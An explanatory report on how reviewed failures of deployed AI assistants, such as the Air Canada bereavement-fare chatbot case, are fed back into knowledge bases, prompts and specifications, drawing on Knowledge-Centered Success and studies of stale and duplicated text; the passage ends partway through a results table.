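# Feeding reviewed failures of deployed AI assistants back into their knowledge bases and behaviour specifications

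## How a reviewed failure becomes a correction

When an AI assistant run by a company or public body gives a bad answer and someone reviews it, the organisation often records the lesson in text that will shape later answers. This text may be an article in the assistant's knowledge base (the documents it searches), an instruction in its prompt, or a written statement of how it should behave. A correction loop is the repeated path from a failure, through review, to a changed text. A small-claims case against a Canadian airline shows how such a loop begins and how little of it outsiders may see.

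### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces part of the reply from Moffatt's screenshot. According to the reply, customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by submitting their ticket on a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

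The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply, bought two one-way tickets for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails over the winter, and on February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent the screenshot. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

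Air Canada still refused to pay, arguing before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why customers should trust the "Bereavement travel" page over the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the site against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of $812.02.

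By that reasoning, an operator cannot excuse a wrong answer on its site by pointing to a correct article elsewhere on the same site. A correction is therefore incomplete until the operator has fixed every wrong copy of the rule.

### How an assistant produces an answer

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. An airline spokesperson said the company had developed the bot before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. In *A Word of Caution*, the law firm McMillan says the bot could have been rule-based, matching keywords to scripted replies, in which case the fault might have been an inaccurate or outdated script.

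Many current assistants instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that they first fetch passages from a corpus and then write a reply based on them. One example is the British government's GOV.UK Chat. Its 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a corpus of roughly 100,000 pages of official guidance, which the software splits into about 700,000 passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

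When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness, given in the government's *AI Insights* guide to RAG, is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector d it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which comes nearer to 1 the more closely the two vectors point the same way. The highest-scoring passages go forward to the language model.

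That formula doesn't measure whether an article is true or how old it is. An airline's abandoned article on refunds after travel would match a question on that subject at least as well as the current article does, and perhaps better, since the current one contains less about it. The team behind GOV.UK Chat added a second ranking step for a similar reason. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that this step weights passages by document type so that more current and relevant guidance ranks highest.

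The language model then receives the chosen passages, the user's question and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. GOV.UK Chat's system prompt instructs the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The model uses these inputs to generate a reply. Its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, do not change. GOV.UK Chat then uses a language model again to check the draft before the user sees it.

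A behaviour specification is a written statement of how an assistant should act, which developers use to guide training, testing or both. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example. The model receives the system prompt in every conversation, but it may never receive the specification, which then affects answers only through the training and testing based on it. An airline's specification might require the assistant to promise a refund only where current policy grants one.

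### Where a correction can land

If an airline ran an assistant like GOV.UK's and a reviewer confirmed the 90-day error, the airline could put the correction in any of six places.

| Place | What the airline would do | How fast it acts | How widely it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing article | Strike out the 90-day sentence | When the search index updates | Every question that retrieves the article | Restore the earlier version |
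| New article | Write a page headed "No refunds after travel" | When the search index updates | Only questions that retrieve the new page | Delete the page |
| System prompt | Add "Never promise a bereavement refund after travel" | From the next conversation after release | Every conversation, including those about baggage | Delete the line and retest |
| Specification | Require a current policy behind every promised refund | Only once developers train or test against it | Every model and product built to the specification | Amend it again; trained models keep what they learned |
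| Test | Store Moffatt's question with the right answer | At the next test run; it changes no answer itself | Every later release that has to pass | Delete or rewrite the test |
| Model weights | Retrain on corrected replies | Slowest | Potentially every answer, related or not | Go back to the earlier weights, losing whatever else the training taught |

When an article is wrong, the most natural repair is to edit it. In GOV.UK Chat, the publishing system sends a message to the search index each time someone publishes or updates a page, so correcting the guidance for human readers also corrects it for the assistant. Knowledge-Centered Success, a support-desk method in which staff review articles each time they use them, depends on such edits. Adding a new article is easier because the author doesn't have to find the faulty one, but the faulty one remains, and a customer's question may then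 retrieve both. The *AI Insights* guide warns that a model given contradictory sources may fabricate details to make its answer coherent.

An instruction in the system prompt applies to every conversation, which makes it an attractive fix after an embarrassing failure. The Government Digital Service rules out fixes for particular queries because its assistant covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. That argument is weaker for an airline with a short list of fare rules and a tribunal order against it. A blunt line in the prompt can be a sensible stopgap while someone finds the faulty article. Such lines become a problem if they accumulate in the prompt after the articles are fixed.

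Retraining is a poor way to correct a single fact. The usual method is fine-tuning, which the companion *AI Insights* guide to generative AI describes as refining a pretrained model's weights by training it again on selected data. Training is slow and costly, and removing data from a trained model is also expensive, whereas removing a document from a corpus is easy. Many operators cannot retrain the model anyway. The GOV.UK team, for example, does no training of its own on Anthropic's models, so it can change only the text given to the model, the software that selects that text, and the tests.

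Unlike the other corrections, a stored test doesn't repair anything. Engineers call it a regression test and rerun it after each change to the prompt or model to check whether the old error has returned. The GOV.UK team keeps questions paired with an "ideal answer" and uses them to evaluate the assistant. Ideal answers can go out of date, and a test based on last year's fare rule will reject the right answer.

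### The steps of the loop

A complete loop has eight steps: detect, review, diagnose, write, approve, publish, check and retire. Air Canada's public record covers only the first two.

In the Air Canada case, the customer found the error. The screenshot that prompted the airline's admission arrived 86 days after the chatbot's reply, and without it there might have been nothing to review. GOV.UK Chat relies less on luck because it stores questions and answers for 12 months and uses automated monitoring to flag possible problems for a person to check. The reviewer then has to decide whether the answer was wrong, and by what standard. Air Canada's representative used the policy page as the standard, but a reviewer could in principle have decided that the chatbot's rule was the better policy.

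Diagnosis means finding which part of the system produced the error. Air Canada's chatbot may have been repeating a rule that the airline had dropped. In 2002 an Air Canada representative posted the airline's bereavement policy on a frequent-flyer forum. It allowed refunds after travel if the customer applied within 90 days of the bereavement (Yiu, 2002, *What are AC's rules on Bereavement Fares?*). An older CTV News guide, *What do Canadian airlines offer in terms of bereavement fares*, describes after-travel refunds on international flights with the same 90-day limit. As late as 2017 a forum user thanked the airline for applying the fare after a trip (JB0591, 2017, *Bereavement Fare*). If the chatbot was repeating an old rule, the error would be a case of decay, in which an article becomes wrong because its text was not updated when the facts changed.

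The old policy matches the chatbot's answer only loosely, though. The chatbot counted the 90 days from the issue of the ticket, while the old policy counted them from the death. CTV's version of the policy also covered international trips, and Moffatt flew within Canada. Somebody may instead have drafted the reply badly. The cause affects the repair, because the airline would need to check everything else it wrote under the old policy if the reply had gone out of date, but other replies by the same writer if it was badly drafted.

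Next someone writes the correction, and someone with authority over the subject approves it. At an airline, the approver should be someone who sets fares, because the person handling the complaint knows what went wrong for one customer but may not know the exceptions. After the new text is published to the live system, someone checks it by asking the assistant the original question in several wordings, along with related questions. For example, a customer who has not yet travelled can still get a bereavement fare, and a clumsy correction could lead the assistant to deny that as well. For this reason, the Government Digital Service measures every change and aims each time to improve at least one of its six quality criteria without harming the others.

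It is not known whether Air Canada did any of this. In *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*, Belanger found no chatbot on the airline's website shortly after the ruling, and the airline did not answer a request to confirm the chatbot's status. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of how organisations respond to AI incidents, records that the airline said it intended to update the chatbot, but does not list any longer-term change.

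A correction needs to be removed once the reason for it no longer applies, and this is the easiest step to forget. In July 2026, Air Canada's *Bereavement travel* page still excluded requests made after travel. If the airline brought those refunds back, an instruction never to promise them would itself become an error.

### Drift, entrenchment and provenance

A corpus or specification drifts when many small changes move it away from its purpose. If Air Canada added a warning to its bereavement article after every complaint, the article could eventually protect the airline from claims instead of helping grieving customers book flights.

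An error becomes entrenched when reusing, copying or endorsing it within the loop makes it harder to remove. If an employee had pasted the chatbot's 90-day reply into a new help article, the assistant would then have had two wrong texts that agreed with each other.

Provenance is the record of where a statement came from, who approved it, when and why. For the 90-day sentence, it would include the author, the policy the author worked from and the date. The tribunal saw no such record. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which proposes a way for insurers to reconstruct losses involving AI, notes that the customer preserved the chatbot's output, while the public decision shows no prompt, model, retrieval or policy-version records from the operator. A scripted bot would have had no prompt or model to record, but its script would still have had an author and a date. The tribunal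 received only a partial screenshot of the policy page, and Rivers had to infer that it was the page behind the link.

These ideas lead to three questions about any correction loop:

- Does the loop drift from its purpose? Answering this takes a statement of the purpose and versions of the text from far enough apart to compare.
- Does it fix errors or entrench them? A corrected article is weak evidence by itself, since the same mistake may survive in a copy or return after the next change.
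- Can a person later trace what changed and why? The test is whether someone who was not there can start from one sentence in a live answer and work back to the failure that prompted it, the evidence the reviewer relied on, and the name of whoever approved the wording.

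## Knowledge-Centered Success: articles reviewed each time they are used

Support desks were correcting their written answers long before language models used them. In one of their methods, Knowledge-Centered Success (KCS), staff check an article whenever they use it to help someone, and fix it on the spot if it is wrong. The main manual, the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Knowledge-Centered Success* (2027), draws on more than thirty years of experience, mostly in customer support and internal help desks. The Consortium, a non-profit association, developed and maintains KCS, and certifies people and software in it. It called the method Knowledge-Centered Service until April 2026.

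KCS has two loops, which the Consortium explains in *Why KCS Works*. In the Solve Loop, staff handle one request at a time. In the Evolve Loop, managers and specialists study what many requests have in common and then change the articles, the way staff work, or the product.

### One case through the Solve Loop

The Solve Loop has four practices: reuse, improve, capture and structure. Staff use them as a case requires, in no fixed order. Suppose a passenger writes to an airline that the refund form "won't take my photo of the death certificate".

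The support agent first records the problem in the passenger's own words. In *Technique 6.1*, the Consortium compares this to police officers securing and photographing a crime scene before the detective arrives. The agent then searches the knowledge base with those words, and searches again as she learns more. She diagnoses the problem only after several searches have failed, because an agent who diagnoses too soon may stop listening or miss an article that already contains the answer.

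Suppose the search finds an article headed "Refund form rejects attachments", which tells passengers to convert the file to PDF. The agent passes this on, and the passenger replies that it worked. The agent then links the article to the case, so that others can see which question it answered. She also adds "won't take my photo" to the article's list of symptoms, to help the next person who describes the problem that way. Under *Technique 2.2*, she may add to customers' descriptions but not rewrite or delete them, even odd ones, because they show how customers perceive the problem.

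If the passenger had replied that the form now rejected PDFs too, the article would have needed a correction. The rule is "flag it or fix it". An agent changes the article herself if she is confident of the correction and trained to make it. Anyone else flags the article, which should bring it to a subject expert's attention.

If there had been no article, the agent would have written one from her notes, using a simple template for the issue, the environment (such as the device or software version), the cause and the resolution. Under the Consortium's *Technique 3.4*, staff capture the customer's context in every case but create an article only when repeated searches have found none. The new article only has to solve this passenger's problem, and later users can extend it.

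### Who may change an article

Every article has a confidence state, which tells staff how far to trust it. The Consortium defines four in *Technique 5.2*.

| State | Meaning | What usually happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Work in Progress | Staff have recorded the problem but have no answer yet | Staff complete, delete or archive it by the time the case closes |
| Not Validated | It has an answer, but staff lack confidence in the content or format | A qualified person reuses it successfully and validates it |
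| Validated | Staff trust the answer, and the article follows the house standard | Someone finds a fault and marks it Not Validated |
| Archived | Staff judged that it had no value and hid it from ordinary searches | It stays reachable from old cases, and staff can restore it |

The right to edit depends on demonstrated skill. A beginner, called a Candidate, can create and change only Not Validated articles, and a Coach reviews the work. A Contributor can validate articles without a Coach. A Publisher can also change Validated articles and make them visible to customers. Organisations vary the details. The University of South Dakota's *Knowledge Centered Service (KCS) Roles Matrix (UFFA)* allows Contributors to fix an article before publication but only flag it afterwards, and customers can flag published articles too. At ServiceNow, a business software company, coaches and managers decide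 together when a Candidate is ready for promotion, based on the quality of the articles rather than the number.

The rule is stricter for articles about policy, regulation or law, which only designated people can create or change, though everyone should be able to flag them. Air Canada's refund rule would belong in this group, so an agent who spotted the 90-day sentence could have flagged it but not deleted it.

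A flagged article generally stays visible to customers while it awaits repair. An agent who thinks the article could harm customers should immediately escalate it to a Coach or subject expert. Human readers can see the article's state and use their judgement, but an AI assistant would keep repeating its content unless the operator had set up the search to exclude flagged articles or pass on the warning.

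### What the Evolve Loop does with many cases

Each link between a case and an article adds to a record of what customers ask and which articles answer their questions. Specialists called Knowledge Domain Experts look for patterns in that record, a practice called knowledge domain analysis. According to the Consortium's *Technique 5.3*, they look for questions that no article answers, articles that searches fail to find, and duplicates. They also look for problems so common that the organisation should remove the cause.

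If hundreds of cases link to the article on rejected attachments, the expert should ask the web team to fix the form. Salesforce teaches the idea with an invented company whose customers report leaking roofs. Staff find that these customers all have the same type of water heater, which installers had attached with a long screw. The installers switch to a shorter screw where necessary and the calls stop, whereas a better article would only have helped agents deal with the leaks.

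The experts also write a few articles themselves, such as ones that combine the content of many related articles or guide staff through a diagnosis. In *Practice 5*, part of the previous version of the guide, the Consortium says that an analysis usually covers thousands of articles and leads to changes in a small number of them.

#### Merging and splitting

Each article should generally cover one cause and one resolution. If the attachment article came to include one fix for the airline's app and another for its website, staff would normally split it. The Consortium allows exceptions, depending on what readers will find clearest.

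Duplicates appear even when everyone follows the method. Two passengers may describe the same problem so differently that the second agent doesn't find the first article and writes another. As later agents add more wordings to each, the two articles grow more alike, until one search returns both. The Consortium's *Technique 4.2*, from the previous version, assigns merging them to the first agent who sees them together. Other duplicates are a sign of poor practice, such as managers setting targets for the number of new articles, agents skipping the search, or teams discouraging people from editing an article that "belongs" to a colleague.

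When staff merge two articles, they move the newer article's content and links into the older one. This preserves the older article's revision history, its link to the first case and its full count of uses, so someone can trace a sentence back to the customers who prompted it. The Consortium also suggests keeping a copy of the version a particular customer received, either in the case record or through version control.

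Merging alone does not settle which of two conflicting answers is right. Choosing the preferred resolution is part of knowledge domain analysis, so a person with expertise still has to do it.

#### What to do with old articles

The Consortium opposes deleting articles just to make the knowledge base smaller. If searches return irrelevant old articles, it advises staff to first check how well the articles describe their context and environment. An archive strategy should take into account when people last viewed, linked or edited an article, whether the organisation still supports the product, and whether important customers still use it. Staff who know the subject should help decide what counts as unused.

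### What the 2026 revision changed

Much of the April 2026 revision reorders or renames existing material. The Consortium's *What's New in Knowledge-Centered Success?* explains that the description of the Solve Loop now starts with reuse, the most common activity, to keep attention on what the organisation already knows. The licensing model, which governs editing rights, is now called the proficiency model because people confused it with software licences. A new technique, Knowledge Optimization, combines domain analysis with expanded advice on archiving.

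In the revision, the Consortium also says its guidance applies whether a person or a machine asks the question, and no matter "who or what is delivering the answer". *The Solve Loop* asks staff to structure knowledge so that both humans and machines can use it. *Practice 1* acknowledges that automation is changing how staff reuse knowledge, but says organisations must still define how they discover what is known and how they record what has been used. Software can draft a new article from case notes, but the Consortium says this does not replace the process for improving existing articles.

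The Consortium has also changed the wording of *Technique 2.3*, and now wants organisations to let "permissioned people and systems" update knowledge during interactions. People earn permission by showing that they understand the method and make consistently good judgements, but the Consortium gives no equivalent route for a system. An operator that let an assistant edit articles would have to decide for itself what counted as proof of competence and who would act as the assistant's Coach.

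The Consortium had not yet written its guidance on what it calls "the care and feeding of AI tools". It planned to add this over the following year to its Knowledge Optimization material and its reference guide on knowledge domain analysis. In the meantime it offered a public guide, *AI Implementation Essentials*, and a fuller "AI Blueprint" for members only. In *Knowledge-Powered AI*, it said that organisations were still discussing ownership and review of AI-written content.

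### The case for review by use

In *Technique 4.1*, from the previous version, the Consortium calls reviewing every new article "a huge waste of time and money". It estimates that staff will rarely or never reuse up to 80% of articles, and gives a rule of thumb that 20% of a knowledge base solves 80% of the issues. By that rule, if a knowledge base of 1,000 articles solves 10,000 cases a year, the 200 most used articles would solve 8,000 of them, or 40 each on average, and the other 800 would solve 2,000, or 2.5 each. A team that gave every article equal attention would spend 80% of its time on the 800 articles that solve only 20% of the cases.

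Staff cannot predict which articles nobody will need, so they can't skip writing those. KCS therefore makes articles easy to write and has staff check only those that someone uses again. The revised version keeps this principle in *Technique 2.1*, under the heading "Reuse is Review".

Review by use also means that the person correcting an article is dealing with the problem it describes. A subject expert working through a list of articles can judge whether the PDF instruction looks right, but the agent on the attachment case knows whether it worked that morning on that passenger's phone, and which words confused the passenger. She can also correct the article immediately. The Consortium estimates that support knowledge starts to lose value 30 days after someone first discovers an issue, while many organisations outside KCS take 60 to 90 days or more to publish an article.

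A simple model shows what the method depends on. Let p be the chance that one use of a faulty article leads to its correction, and assume that p is the same each time. The expected number of uses up to and including the one that brings the correction is then

1/p.

If agents catch the fault half the time, it takes two uses on average to catch it. This average doesn't depend on how often people use the article, so a quiet article should mislead no more people than a busy one before someone corrects it, though its fault will last longer. This is an argument for leaving unused articles alone, provided that agents keep catching faults at a high rate and no single wrong answer does too much harm.

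### Rare articles and unnoticed errors

Both conditions can fail. The Consortium argues that a seldom-used article can be worth more than a popular one, because staff remember the popular knowledge, while the people who knew the old answer may have forgotten it or left. That is a good reason to keep the article, but it also suggests that p may be low for rarely used articles, because the agent who finally opens one will find it hard to notice that it is wrong.

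The Consortium has a partial reply. Knowledge Domain Experts look at whole collections of articles, which it counts as a response to demand across the organisation. But they look at unused articles mainly to improve searches or decide whether to archive them, which is different from checking whether the articles are still true. The Consortium's general rule is also strict: "If we are reviewing articles in absence of demand, we are not doing KCS."

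Some organisations do schedule reviews. The software company GitLab runs reports on articles due for review and asks subject experts to check that they are accurate, complete and current, according to its *Knowledge Article Review Process*, last changed in February 2026. The reviewers also check whether people view the articles and link them to support tickets. A schedule makes most sense where one wrong answer can do serious damage, as with refund rules, medical advice or safety instructions. KCS restricts who can edit policy articles, but this doesn't determine when the articles are reviewed.

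The next section covers how to measure how quickly unused articles become inaccurate. The other difficulty arises when an assistant reuses the articles.

When the human agent sent the PDF instruction, she learned whether it worked. An assistant may send the same instruction and get no reply, whether the passenger solved the problem, gave up or phoned the airline. The Consortium answers that customers soon complain about an article if it confuses them or fails to solve their problem. That is plausible when a form still rejects a file, but much less so when an article promises a later refund, because the customer, like Moffatt, has no reason to doubt the promise until the company refuses to pay.

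In the model, if only one wrong answer in 50 led to a complaint that anyone acted on, it would take 50 uses on average to get a faulty article corrected, compared with two when agents catch half the faults. These figures are invented, but an assistant really can increase how often an article is used while removing the person who reviewed it.

An assistant's use of an article may even go unrecorded. In *How can we track knowledge articles used to generate Now Assist answers?* (2025), a thread on ServiceNow's user forum, a customer reported that an article behind an AI-generated answer gained a view only if the reader clicked its link. A reply quoted ServiceNow's support page, which confirmed that the product had no ready-made report on which articles had done most to keep users out of live chats, and suggested searching the system's logs instead. In *Technique 1.3*, the Consortium warns that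 organisations that cannot connect a question with the answer provided are at a disadvantage. Staff could archive an article that the assistant used every day because it appeared to have had no readers for a year.

Counting the assistant's uses creates the opposite risk. Some Consortium members use a "conveyor belt" to publish articles while staff are still learning KCS. After staff have reused an article three times, a five-day timer starts. Unless an employee stops the process during those five days, the article becomes visible to customers, whether or not anyone has validated it. The Consortium presents this as a temporary measure, and it makes some sense when three people have tried the answer. But if three automated replies counted as three reuses, an assistant could entrench an untested article and make it public just by repeating it.

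In *The Evolve Loop*, the Consortium says the two loops together are "self-correcting" if staff handle each event correctly. An operator could meet that condition by recording every article the assistant retrieves and counting a retrieval as a review only once someone has confirmed the outcome. This fits the method, because in *Technique 6.2* the Consortium asks for tools that connect use of an article to the resolution of the case. ByteDance's Vigil, a later case in which an assistant edits its own knowledge base, raises the question of whether software can also do the reviewing.

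### Evidence from promoters and from outside

Most figures in favour of KCS come from people who promote it or sell software for it. In *Indikatoren für Kompetenz*, the German version of its list of proficiency indicators, the Consortium puts the gain in a support team's capacity at "usually 20-30%". In *From Service to Success*, it also said that companies using KCS had "proven" faster and more impactful success with AI than traditional support organisations, but gave no figures.

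ServiceNow, which sells knowledge-management software, reported in a conference abstract that its staff solved cases with articles attached a median of 40% faster. An attached article usually means someone had already solved the problem, so those cases may have been easier from the start. The company also reported a 200% increase in new articles. That could reflect healthy growth in a young programme, but the Consortium expects the creation rate to fall as a programme matures and warns against rewarding staff for producing articles.

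Less flattering reports deserve more weight because their sources have little reason to invent them. The Consortium acknowledges that some organisations achieve large improvements and then "see the system slowly die" as staff lose interest. It blames a failure to get articles out to customers, which leaves staff answering the same questions as before. *Common Challenges at the Intersection of KCS and AI* reports that getting staff and leaders to embrace the method was among the most common answers when the Consortium asked people registering for an event on KCS and AI what they found hardest. A service desk that had adopted some KCS habits wrote for Informa Connect, an events company, that it did not yet measure reuse consistently and inferred its knowledge metrics from outcomes. None of these accounts compares a KCS team with a similar team that reviews articles on a schedule.

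Academic work on articles written for AI assistants is more independent of KCS, though it doesn't test the method. *Toward a knowledge management method for training customer support AI agents*, a workshop paper by Dzenuska and Rudzajs from the BIR 2025 business informatics conference, reports a survey of support leaders at 20 software companies that had introduced AI agents or were doing so. Three-quarters of the leaders had found it challenging to give the agent knowledge of their products. The most common faults were partial answers, reported by 90%, and misleading or invented answers, reported by 80%. To fix the answers, 90% rewrote articles and 80% restructured them.

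The researchers also tested a set of writing rules at one European software company. Its knowledge manager revised ten articles and wrote two questions with ideal answers for each. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered the 20 questions, first from the old articles and then from the new ones. Average cosine similarity to the ideal answers rose from 0.42 to 0.62, and 18 of the 20 answers improved on that measure. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using the meaning of each word in context, rose from 0.72 to 0.79. Human ratings rose by 0.9 points for truthfulness and 1.25 points for usability.

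This evidence is encouraging but thin. The same person wrote the revised articles and the ideal answers, so some of the gain in similarity may come from shared wording. Dzenuska also works for Visma, whose software the sample article covers. Two answers got worse on every measure. The headings in the revised text did not identify the right instructions, and the revision lacked information that the ideal answer contained. An agent who reviews articles while using them would probably catch such an omission when a customer asked for the missing step, whereas a team rewriting articles in bulk needs stored test questions to find it.

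One of the writing rules also conflicts with KCS. The Consortium advises staff to write "complete thoughts, not complete sentences", which is quick for an agent with a customer waiting. Dzenuska and Rudzajs require full sentences, and paragraphs that make sense on their own. Their rule helps in retrieval-augmented generation, because the model may receive one passage without the rest of the article. Without its heading, a note such as "PDF only" doesn't show which form it refers to.

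The study measured answers immediately after the rewrite and did not track how the company kept the articles up to date. The researchers want staff to overwrite an outdated article as soon as its subject changes, ideally the same business day. They did not settle whether companies should replace old articles outright or keep dated versions alongside the new ones.

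## How fast written knowledge goes out of date and duplicates itself

KCS leaves an article alone until someone opens it. The risk depends on how quickly articles become wrong in the meantime and how many copies of a wrong rule exist by the time someone notices it.

Published rates of ageing and duplication in company support articles are hard to find. ServiceNow's *Identify and resolve duplicate articles* (2026) describes a dashboard that lists likely duplicates and charts their number over the year, but gives no typical figures. *WixQA* (2025), a test set for assistants, includes 6,221 real support articles from the website builder Wix. It is a single snapshot, so it can't show how quickly articles go out of date. However, 32% of the articles concern features Wix did not support, and these will need an edit if Wix adds the features. *AvalancheBench* (2026) contains outdated and conflicting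 support articles, but they belong to a fictional software company, so their number reflects the test's design. The best measurements come from other large bodies of text.

### How quickly text goes wrong

A systematic review gathers the trials of a medical treatment and often pools their results. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) examined 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 for the first sign that each needed updating. Such signs included new trials that changed whether a result was statistically significant, shifted the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed a new harm. The median time to the first sign was 5.5 years, but 7% of the reviews needed updating by the day they were published, 15% within a year and 23% within two.

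These figures suggest that reviews went out of date at a fairly steady rate. Of the 93 that were sound at publication, eight needed updating by the end of the first year and another eight by the end of the second, or about 0.8% a month. From then until the median, the rate was about 1% a month.

A review that needs updating may still be right. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covers 682 reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. By June 2017, 293 of them (43%) had an update based on a new search. Of the 204 updates that pooled results for the main outcome, only eight had a changed conclusion. A decay rate therefore means little without a definition of what counts as wrong. An airline's rate, for example, would be ambiguous if it counted an old screenshot of the refund form as decay alongside a wrong refund rule.

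Software advice shows a different pattern. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched a question-and-answer site for programmers for comments with words such as "deprecated" or "outdated". They found 52,177 answers with such comments, though a hand check suggested that a quarter were false alarms. In 58.4% of cases the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably already obsolete when posted. That share may be inflated, because new answers get more attention than answers that become obsolete years later. Correction loops could still have the same problem, since an expert who writes a correction from memory may repeat an outdated rule.

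Users seldom fixed obsolete answers, even after someone had noticed the problem. Among 669 answers that the researchers confirmed as obsolete, users updated 20.5% and posted a new answer in 6.3% of cases, after an average of 118 days. In another test, which didn't depend on commenters, the researchers looked for answers that cited an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. A newer RFC had replaced the cited one in 10,793 answers, and users had updated only 611 of them (5.7%).

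The study doesn't provide a decay rate. Node.js had the highest share of answers flagged as obsolete by commenters, at only 0.36%, and that figure depends on how often readers comment. Deleting every obsolete answer wouldn't have been a good idea, because 63.8% of the confirmed cases could still help people using older software.

### A model of decay between checks

Suppose that correct articles go wrong at a constant rate r, and that staff check every article every T months and fix whatever is wrong. An article that was right at its last check is still right t months later with probability e^(−rt). Averaging this over the T months between checks gives (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT), so the average share of stale articles is

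1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT).

If articles go out of date at a rate r of 2% a month and staff check them every 12 months (T), rT is 0.24 and e^(−0.24) is about 0.787. The average stale share is then 1 − 0.213/0.24, or about 11%. If staff check everything at once, the share rises from zero just after a check to 21% just before the next. Quarterly checks would cut the average to 3% but take four times the work. The 2% rate is only an illustration. At 1% a month, close to the rate for medical reviews, yearly checks would leave an average of about 6% of articles stale.

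The formula assumes that every check catches every stale article. If reviewers missed half of the stale articles at each yearly check, then in the long run about 18% of articles would be stale right after a check and about 27% would be stale on average, more than twice what the formula predicts.

Real articles can also go out of date together, and some last much longer than others. A new fare policy can make fifty articles wrong at once, while an article on how to find a seat number may stay correct for a decade. The airline would do better to check those fifty on the day the policy changes than to wait for the annual review. The formula also estimates the share of articles that are stale, which can differ from the share of answers that are wrong. If the stale 11% included the refund rule that customers ask about most, far more than 11% of answers could be wrong.

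Finally, the model treats each article as separate, so it can't show what happens when several articles state the same rule.

### How much text is copied, and how often it disagrees

The largest measurement of copying comes from hospitals. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million notes written from 2015 to 2020 on almost two million patients in the Penn Medicine health system. The study counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and found that 50.1% of the 33 billion words were copies. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses paraphrases.

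The duplicated share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Part of this rise may come from the study's design, because the collection starts in 2015 and a passage copied from a 2014 note would have looked new.

Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the copying to the software's design rather than to carelessness. The software is built around a new note for each visit, so clinicians copy old text forward to keep important facts in view. The researchers warn that copied errors can spread through a record until nobody can correct them all, but they didn't count such errors. A support desk that follows KCS should produce fewer copies, since its staff edit the existing article. A desk that saves every reviewed failure as a new note would risk the same duplication as the hospital.

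Duplicated knowledge does little harm while the copies agree and are correct. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, measured how often texts in one collection disagree. They drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024 and used a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The model flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, a rate of 3.3% (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). This is a minimum, because the search can miss contradictions. The search also can't detect an error on which every article agrees.

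The researchers also built a separate collection of 331 contradictions, of which 54.7% were disagreements about numbers. In one, an article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title in 1515, while a table elsewhere dates it 23 years earlier, to the year he was born. Each statement looks plausible on its own. A contradiction between one help page that says 90 days and another that says 60 would be just as hard to spot.

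### Why correcting one copy of three is not enough

An airline might state its refund rule on a policy page, in a help article about bereavement and in a saved reply for support agents. All three contain the old 90-day rule, and a reviewer corrects only the policy page. The table shows the chance that the assistant still receives the old rule, assuming that the three texts match a customer's question equally well and that the search picks among them at random.

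| Copies corrected | Search fetches one | Search fetches two | Search fetches all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Two of three | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After the first correction, only one of these passages has been corrected, so an assistant that fetches two will always see the old rule. Fetching more passages usually raises the chance of including the right one, but here it also brings in uncorrected ones.

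Search engines rank passages instead of picking them at random, and an operator can make them favour recent text. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia in 2024, keeping both the old and the new articles. Without date weighting, the top five results included an outdated document for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. Favouring recent documents cut the outdated figure to 49.5%, but also cut the current figure to 70.2%, a loss of the right document for about one question in six.

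### What an outdated passage does to the answer

A model that receives both the old rule and the new one might still choose correctly, and Ouyang and colleagues tested this with three models. In the first condition, each model received one current passage and two irrelevant ones. In the second, it also received one outdated passage. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

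| Model | Correct answers, without and with the outdated passage | Wrong or misleading answers, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0%, 80.8% | 4.3%, 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4%, 68.5% | 4.9%, 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2%, 53.7% | 4.1%, 19.9% |

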